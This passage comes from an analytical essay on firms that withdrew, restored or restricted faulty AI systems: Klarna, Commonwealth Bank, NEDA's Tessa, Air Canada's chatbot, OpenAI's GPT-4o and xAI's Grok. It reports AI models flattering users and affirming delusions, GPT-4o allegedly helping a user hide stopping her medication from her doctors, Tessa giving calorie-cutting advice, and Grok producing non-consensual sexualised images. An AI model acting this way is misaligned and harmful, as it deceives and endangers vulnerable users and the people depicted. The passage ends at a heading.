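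Often the firm can also replace one AI system with another. If Fable 5 became unavailable, a business could run the simulated office tasks on Gemini 3.5 Flash for less than a fifth of the price, and would complete 92.0% of them instead of 97.7%. It would have to pay to connect and test the new model, but it would not go back to paying wages for the work. The firm faces the full wage gap when the available models share the fault, or when the only safe remedy is to have a person do the work.

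## Customer-service staff replaced by chatbots: Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and an eating-disorder helpline

The Swedish payments company Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) all set out to use an AI system for work that people had been doing, and all three soon had problems. Klarna and the bank went back to using people, but only NEDA is known to have taken its system out of use.

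### Klarna

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. It began 2023 with steep losses, and that December it stopped hiring anyone except engineers. Early in 2024 it launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to figures OpenAI published, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to profit in 2024. That is about $57,000 for each of the 700 jobs, or $29 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. Either Klarna was paying far more than the lowest available rate for agents, or the estimate included more than their pay.

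In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a human. The new recruits would work remotely, and he hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna hired through outside firms.

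Klarna was recruiting people for the harder conversations without withdrawing or restricting its AI assistant, though many headlines treated the recruitment as a retreat from AI. A week later, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was still handling 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people. Klarna had also given it new work, such as explaining to customers why the company had turned them down for a service.

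Klarna also told Kantrowitz that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that they came back with the same problem 25% less often, and that a chat took two minutes instead of eleven. The figures all come from Klarna, and they are hard to reconcile with "lower quality". Perhaps the assistant gets the easy questions and human agents get the disputes. If so, the assistant could match their average score while giving worse service on any given kind of question.

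Siemiatkowski told investors that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). The period this covers is unclear, but if it is a year, the saving is $15 million a quarter. Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1,009 million, an adjusted operating profit of $21 million and a net loss of $65 million for the third quarter of 2026. Losing a saving of that size would erase most of the adjusted profit, so Klarna has a strong reason to repair the assistant's faults and keep it running.

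No regulator or court forced the change of 2025. More than a year after the launch, Siemiatkowski presented it as a judgement about the brand, and he did not say when Klarna first noticed the lower quality. Accounts of who lost work differ. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) mentions layoffs, but Siemiatkowski later said nobody at Klarna had lost a job, according to CX Foundation (2026). By his account, which does not cover the outside firms' employees, the company bought less outside labour and did not replace people who left.

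### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced it no longer needed 45 people who answered customers' calls, because it had introduced an AI voice bot. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

Even if the claim was right, it barely supports cutting 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls a week take 333 hours, which is about nine full-time jobs of 38 hours. To fill 45 jobs, each call would have to last 51 minutes. Staff also wait between calls and do other work, but that would have to take up most of their week to explain the difference.

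Employees told the Finance Sector Union that calls were in fact rising. According to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank was offering overtime and directing team leaders to answer the phones. The union said the bank would not be open about call volumes and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank reversed the layoffs in August, days before the next hearing. It apologised and told the trade publication HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

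The bank had the call records, so it was better placed than anyone to test its claim before announcing the cuts. Employees who could see the phones ringing, and a union that could take their evidence to a tribunal, forced it to reverse them. Their complaint was about the jobs, and the union did not claim that the bank had switched off the voice bot. The reversal was also cheap, because only weeks had passed and the bank could offer the 45 employees their existing jobs without having to recruit and train anyone.

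### Tessa and the helpline

NEDA, a charity, had run a helpline by phone and online for more than 20 years. A few paid employees and many volunteers staffed it, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. NEDA closed the service in May 2023 and offered a chatbot called Tessa in its place, as WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reported.

Researchers designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. The harmful advice came from AI features added later, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023). Tessa recommended that users eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day to lose one or two pounds a week. Experts say such advice encourages the behaviour that leads to eating disorders, according to *Eating disorder hotline gets rid of AI chatbot for giving ‘harmful’ advice* in Becker's Hospital Review. Gizmodo reported that an activist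 who tried the chatbot said it had pressed her to keep measuring herself.

*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* reports that NEDA at first dismissed an advocate's complaint, then deleted its denial once evidence supported her. On 30 May, NEDA announced that it had learned of the problem the night before and had taken its chatbot, Tessa, down until further notice. It had announced the plan to replace the helpline less than a week earlier (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*).

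NEDA had much less to lose by withdrawing its chatbot, Tessa, than Klarna had. Tessa brought in no sales and could not have saved much more than the pay of a few employees and the cost of organising volunteers. The charity exists to help people with eating disorders, so a chatbot that told them to diet threatened its reputation. Under the decision rule, NEDA stood to gain little by continuing and to bear a large share of the loss itself.

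The withdrawal left users with neither the staff nor the chatbot. The helpline had served about 190 people a day. In its announcement, NEDA promised to investigate the program. It is unclear whether a staffed service ever came back.

### Air Canada's liability for its chatbot

Tessa's users could complain in public, but a customer who has lost money may also be able to sue. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and did not get it.

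In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided the case a year later in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions and called it "a remarkable submission".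 He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Business Law Today acknowledges that the tribunal is not a court, but takes the ruling as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes the ruling as an incremental step, because earlier law dealt with automated tools that follow a fixed program.

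Liability of this kind shifts part of the cost of missed errors from the customer to the employer, which raises the employer's cost per accepted task by an amount that depends on how many customers claim. Suppose a chatbot saves $1 on each enquiry, and one customer in 500 receives a false promise that would cost the employer $812 at a tribunal. If every misled customer claimed, the employer would pay an average of $1.62 per enquiry and would do better to switch the chatbot off. If only one in 50 claimed, it would pay about 3 cents and keep nearly all of the saving. The employer would break even if about 62% claimed. The real share is probably far lower, since Moffatt needed a screenshot and 15 months to recover $650.88.

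A company can also correct the false answer, which is cheaper than switching the chatbot off. A ruling like this one therefore gives a company more reason to check what its chatbot tells people, but rarely enough reason to withdraw it.

### Which harms reach the employer

Poor service hurt Klarna and Commonwealth Bank directly. Callers ring again when a bank's voice bot does not answer their questions, and the bank pays overtime. Some of a payments company's customers shop with a competitor if they cannot get a dispute resolved. Both companies noticed the problem without a lawsuit because it affected their own staffing or brand.

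Tessa's advice could have seriously harmed users without any consequences for NEDA. A user who followed it might have become ill months later and never linked the illness to the advice. Someone with an eating disorder might even have welcomed a calorie-cutting target and rated the conversation highly. NEDA found out within days because an activist had evidence and knew enough about eating disorders to recognise the danger.

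A chatbot's false statement about money is more likely to be discovered when it favours the customer than when it favours the company. Moffatt discovered the chatbot's mistake because it had promised a refund that the airline then refused. If it had wrongly told a customer that no refund was available, the customer would probably have believed it and not pursued the claim. The airline would have kept the money, and its records would have shown a short conversation with no follow-up. Klarna's measures of repeat enquiries and chat length would count that conversation as a success. An employer who relies on such measures can sincerely believe that its chatbot works well despite such errors.

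### Getting the staff back

Dismissing staff makes it slower and more expensive to withdraw a chatbot later. The firm in the earlier example, with a million enquiries a year, would pay an extra $5 million a year to go back from its chatbot to local staff. It can move its former customer-service staff back within days if it has kept them in other jobs. If it has dismissed them and needs 100 new people, at $10,000 each for recruitment and training, it must find another $1 million. If hiring takes three months, about 250,000 enquiries will arrive in that time, and the firm will have to leave them unanswered or let the faulty chatbot handle them. A manager in that position has a reason to keep the chatbot running even after deciding to withdraw it.

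The same thing can happen without any dismissals. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski expects Klarna's whole workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 because about a fifth of its employees leave each year. A customer-service team that lost people at that rate and hired nobody would lose about half its staff in three years, along with what they knew about the work. Klarna has some protection because it uses outside firms and can buy more hours from them, provided they still have trained people.

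Most employers have not gone this far. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025, only 20% had reduced their staff because of AI, and 55% were handling more customers with a stable number of employees. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) put the share that had made layoffs because of AI, or planned to by early 2027, at 31%. That figure includes plans, so actual cuts may not have grown.

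Employers that cut staff because of AI appear to reverse those cuts often, though the evidence is weak. Careerminds, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, polled 600 human-resources professionals in February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous year. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that, of the organisations whose layoffs were due to AI, 32.7% had already rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and 35.6% for more than half. Careerminds makes its money from layoffs, and its poll covers all kinds of jobs, not just customer service. Gartner predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will have rehired people for similar work under different job titles. It also says that broader economic conditions, and not automation alone, influenced most recent cuts. If so, some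 of the rehiring may reflect better business conditions rather than how well the AI worked.

An employer that rehires staff may still keep its AI system running. The Washington Times (2026) reported that customer complaints had led online retailers and financial technology companies to quietly rehire some of the people they had replaced. It also reported that IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta had added workers in redefined roles to help steer the companies' AI services.

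## GPT-4o: a chatbot withdrawn, restored for paying users and retired

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank ran chatbots to save money on staff. OpenAI sells its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public, so it gains when people enjoy using it and return. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI rolled back one version of GPT-4o, withdrew the model from ChatGPT, restored it for paying users and then withdrew it again.

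### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong. When one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. Some replies were more dangerous, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model supported outright delusions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

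OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of the mistake. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a request, and software scores each one on several measures, such as whether it is correct, safe and likely to please users. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main measure, which had limited flattery.

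An invented example shows how giving user approval more weight in training can make a model more flattering. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main measure and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training favours it.

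The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings and habits of a small number of users given the update with those of other users. The people who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

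Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. Four employees said users of the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure of success inside the company.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before the release, and the company gave more weight to good user figures than to their judgement.

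After two days of complaints about the update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn version had brought people back more often, so usage figures were not the only factor in OpenAI's decision.

However, OpenAI went back only as far as the version from late March, which became the default again despite having a milder form of the same sycophancy. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. An earlier version would have been less sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

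### What OpenAI knew about attachment

OpenAI had further warnings in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company was searching users' conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress, so it knew about the problem but not how widespread it was.

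OpenAI also did its own research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveying more than 4,000 users and running a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have turned to the chatbot more. In either case, when a company tries to raise daily use, some of the users who best meet that goal will be among its most vulnerable.

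### Withdrawn and restored

In August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Users protested, and some said that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because of requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only subscribers got GPT-4o back (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

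OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users of its paid Plus and Pro plans had asked for more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

GPT-4o was riskier than GPT-5 by OpenAI's own measurements. *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published after GPT-5's launch, reported that GPT-5's rate of poor responses in mental-health emergencies was more than 25% lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI may not have had that exact figure when it restored GPT-4o, but it already knew why it had designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic.

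OpenAI then restricted the restored model. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had chosen. By late October it had introduced such a system. A subscriber could therefore keep GPT-4o for most purposes and still get a safer model when the software recognised a crisis.

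### Users in crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI first estimated what share of users show signs of crisis. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time. Clinicians also compared answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations, and the last column shows how much less often they judged GPT-5's answers undesirable.

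| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The estimates are rough. Detection software always flags some healthy people, and when the condition is rare, these errors can greatly inflate the estimate. If the software wrongly flagged 3 users in 10,000, they would make up nearly half of the 7 in 10,000 in the first row. It also misses some people who have the condition, and some users appear in more than one row. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers.

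The first two rows show that a small difference between models can affect many people. If GPT-4o had still been answering everyone, a fault that affected one in a hundred of the users with suicidal plans would have reached 12,000 people a week. The rows do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since any group of 800 million includes many people in crisis. They also cover every model in ChatGPT, so they do not measure how many of these people were talking to GPT-4o.

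The same post makes the August decision look more defensible and the later ones less so. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as intended only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the updated version. On emotional attachment, the score rose from 50% to 97%. In August, OpenAI was choosing between an old model with serious faults and a new one that still had many of them. By late October it had a much safer model, which strengthened the case for withdrawing GPT-4o, but it kept GPT-4o on sale for over three more months.

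In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees, four of whom described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

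OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company pays attention to whether users return because a return shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but return figures don't distinguish users who have solved a problem from those who cannot stop using ChatGPT.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the harm at least partly on Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which are common among the heaviest users.

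The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more lawsuits that November. Four concerned suicides or other deaths, and in the other three the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had harmed them psychologically. The lawyers blamed features that make the product attractive, including its memory for personal details, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability. They argued that these features together fostered dependency, and that OpenAI had neither tested the product properly nor warned users.

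On 3 February 2026 a judge combined 12 cases into one proceeding in San Francisco (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move. The Raines and the bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams opposed it. Adams's son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The judge put all the cases on hold until the court system assigned a trial judge. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the cases share the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product.

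The proceeding has moved slowly. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026, a year after the Raines sued, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A separate federal suit over the Adams killing is going ahead, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

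A newer case concerns the period after OpenAI restored GPT-4o. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on or about 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI retired the model. Her parents claim that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to come off her seizure medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that she had used a model it has since discontinued. No court has yet tested the claims. If they are true, she was relying on a model that OpenAI had already withdrawn once, five months before she asked about her dose.

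Independent research partly supports the general allegation. The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, a Russian-language report on the Wan case, cites an April 2026 study from the City University of New York and King's College London. The study found that GPT-4o tended to go along with users' delusions, including when they asked about giving up psychiatric drugs. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, broke off such conversations and advised people to seek help. The study also found the fault in models from other companies, so switching from ChatGPT to a competitor would not necessarily have made a user safer.

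State governments later sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits cover much more than GPT-4o. The states accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of undermining safety in the pursuit of profit, and that the company says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

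Lawsuits raise *s*, the operator's share of the loss in the decision rule, but only late and by an unpredictable amount. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it received income from subscribers immediately, while any damages were years away. OpenAI could still end up owing large amounts. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and the states' complaints against OpenAI resemble those against Meta.

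### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had built the warmth and creative help users wanted into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not cite safety or the lawsuits as a reason. The announcement came one day before the court hearing on whether to combine the lawsuits, but nothing else connects the two events.

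In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people. The number would be 800,000 if the company had counted all 800 million weekly users, though fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, since free users no longer had the option. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

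Even so, OpenAI had little income to lose. If every remaining user paid $20 a month and cancelled in protest, the company would lose $24 million a year with 100,000 such users, or $192 million with 800,000. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in late 2025. Users protested again, with much the same complaint that the new model's personality was cold, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

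OpenAI retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT and kept it available through its API, the paid service that lets other companies build products on its models. An app developer could therefore keep offering GPT-4o to the public under another name, possibly without ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress.

Complaints about ChatGPT continued after GPT-4o was removed. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after the removal. His parents claim that ChatGPT encouraged dark ideas about life and death and never alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a court agrees, some of the danger came from the product as a whole rather than from one unusually agreeable model.

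### Money and the other explanations

OpenAI could have restored GPT-4o in August 2025 for reasons other than income. Some users were attached to it, and taking away something that a fragile person treats as a friend can itself do harm, which would justify a gradual withdrawal. But OpenAI gave free users no such period, though they can be just as attached as paying ones. A policy for protecting attached users would also have closed the model to new users and set an end date at the start.

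Other users had lost a useful tool. A writer who had spent months learning how to get good ideas out of GPT-4o could not immediately transfer all of that skill to GPT-5. This explanation fits both OpenAI's statement that people needed more time and its retirement of GPT-4o once better replacements existed. It does not explain why only subscribers got that time, although they may have used ChatGPT for work more often than free users did.

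Doubts about GPT-5 were reasonable too, given how the August version later scored on OpenAI's own tests. But the protesters mostly complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some of that coldness came from the changes that made it safer. Turley's October message shows that OpenAI treated the coldness as a competitive problem.

All three explanations can be true alongside a commercial motive, because attachment, habits and dislike of the replacement all make it harder for customers to switch models, and those customers may cancel. The commercial motive is clearest in the decision to restore GPT-4o only for paying users. Running an old model for hundreds of millions of free users would have been expensive, and that may be the only reason they were excluded, but it is also a commercial reason. The decision to bring the model back at all is weaker evidence, since a company that cared only about its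 users' wishes might have done the same.

Replika, an app that lets people create AI companions, is an earlier example. In 2020 it ran on OpenAI's technology, and many users fell in love with their companions. When it began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The two companies parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and then restored it for existing users. Like OpenAI, it gave people back something they had come to depend on. But restoring a feature only for existing users limits how many more people can become dependent on it, whereas anyone who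 took out a ChatGPT subscription that autumn could start talking to GPT-4o.

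## Grok's image tool: sexualised pictures of real people and the limits placed on it

In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, limited some of the image features of its chatbot Grok to subscribers, after an outcry over people using it to edit photographs of strangers so that they appeared undressed. Many of the people harmed were not xAI customers, so they could not protest by cancelling a subscription. OpenAI had also limited a model, GPT-4o, to subscribers, but it did so after customers asked for the model back.

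### What Grok did and how often

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, the social network it also runs. Anyone with an account could have Grok alter a photograph with a request as simple as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes" (SpaceDaily). Grok then posted the result on X. The feature was free up to a daily limit (Thomson, *Musk’s Grok limits image generation to paid users on X*). A flood of requests began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini (The Decoder, *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*).

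The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI software, it classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). In the sample, 101 sexualised images appeared to show children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Because that estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors by the software or in judging age could widen it.

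The New York Times (2026) ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One model picked out pictures of women, the other judged whether they were sexual, and the newspaper checked a selection by hand. It arrived at a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. This figure is also an extrapolation, because it exceeds the number of images examined.

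The research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the pictures, and Google's Gemini model classified someone as 18 or younger in 2%, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). The 2% can include 18-year-olds, who are adults, so it is not directly comparable with the CCDH's count of children.

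The CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so none of these totals is a count of victims. Some of the 3 million images may show willing adults or people who do not exist. That caveat does not apply to the pictures of real children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, one user turned a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini, and the post was still up on 15 January, as were 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample.

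### Warnings before the launch

For the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress people since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Users also complained publicly, and one post in June drew more than 27 million views.

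For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. X's filters were also badly suited to the new tool, because they usually caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which would not include a newly edited photograph. Several of the newspaper's sources are anonymous, and neither Musk nor xAI responded to its detailed questions.

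EU law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. X had filed three annual risk reports, but none of them assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

### The company's steps

The first explanation was a post from Grok's own account on 2 January, which said that "lapses in safeguards" had led Grok to make sexualised images of children and that it was "urgently" fixing them (Ashraf's *Grok Attributes Surge In Sexual Images To Lapse In Safeguards* (2026)). A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what the company believed, and xAI's representatives did not respond to questions for Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok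 to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). Some offending pictures disappeared from X, but the tool remained available to everyone, so these steps cost no revenue and prevented little harm.

On 8 and 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images (Nolan, 2026). The number of explicit deepfakes fell noticeably, according to LexisNexis (2026). But the limit applied mainly to requests to Grok in public posts. The Verge found that any X user could still reach the editing tools by another route (Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* (2026)), and the separate Grok app remained open to people who didn't pay. The paywall therefore reduced the public display of the pictures more than people's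 ability to make them.

On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok undressing real people. It kept the paywall, which it called an "extra layer of protection" (LexisNexis, *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*, 2026). The block covered pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". xAI promised the same for the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such pictures in the app afterwards.

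This was the first step to refuse paying customers something they wanted, so it probably reduced use and perhaps income. But its limits followed the law, and a woman whose picture circulates among her colleagues is just as humiliated where such images are legal. In terms of the decision rule, xAI restricted the tool where its own share of the loss, *s*, was likely to be high, and left it running where *s* was lower.

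Reuters had nine reporters in the United States and Britain test the new limits by uploading photographs of themselves or colleagues fully clothed. In private chats, Grok still produced sexualised and humiliating pictures, even after the reporters warned that the person had not consented, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026). After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one to build software that detects abusive content.

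### Why a paywall is an ambiguous safeguard

A paywall can reduce harm. Subscribers have given X their card details, as TechSpot (2026) points out, so anyone who makes an illegal picture has reason to fear that the police will find them. The price and the effort of signing up also put off people who are only joking or curious. X had only about 4.4 million Premium subscribers, fewer than 1% of its users, according to Social Media Today. If people who wanted to undress strangers in pictures were no more likely to subscribe than anyone else, a complete paywall would have shut out more than 99% of them.

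Paying users were probably more likely to request sexualised pictures of real people, since people who badly want a function are the ones who pay for it. A free user who asked for a picture got the reply "You can subscribe to unlock these features" and a link to the sign-up page. Critics accused the company of making money from abuse. That criticism had some merit between 9 and 14 January, because X was offering subscribers the function that had caused the harm. A safeguard aimed at the harm would have refused the same request from anybody. Once X blocked such requests, the paywall was easier to defend, since it could help identify people who got round the block.

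Direct income from new subscribers was probably small. If the paywall raised the number of Premium subscribers by 1%, and each new subscriber paid a hypothetical $10 a month, it would bring in about $5.3 million a year, less than 0.2% of xAI's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion. The company may have gained more from lower computing costs, since every free picture used computing capacity. Musk had posted that heavy use was slowing Grok down and that xAI was adding computers. But the paywall also turned away people who wanted harmless pictures, which a company trying to raise usage would count as a loss.

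Because the paywall may have paid for itself, it is weak evidence of how much the operator would give up for safety. An operator indifferent to the victims could have introduced it, and so could one that wanted to curb the images quickly while its engineers worked on a block. The five days between the paywall and the block are consistent with either motive.

### Musk's defence

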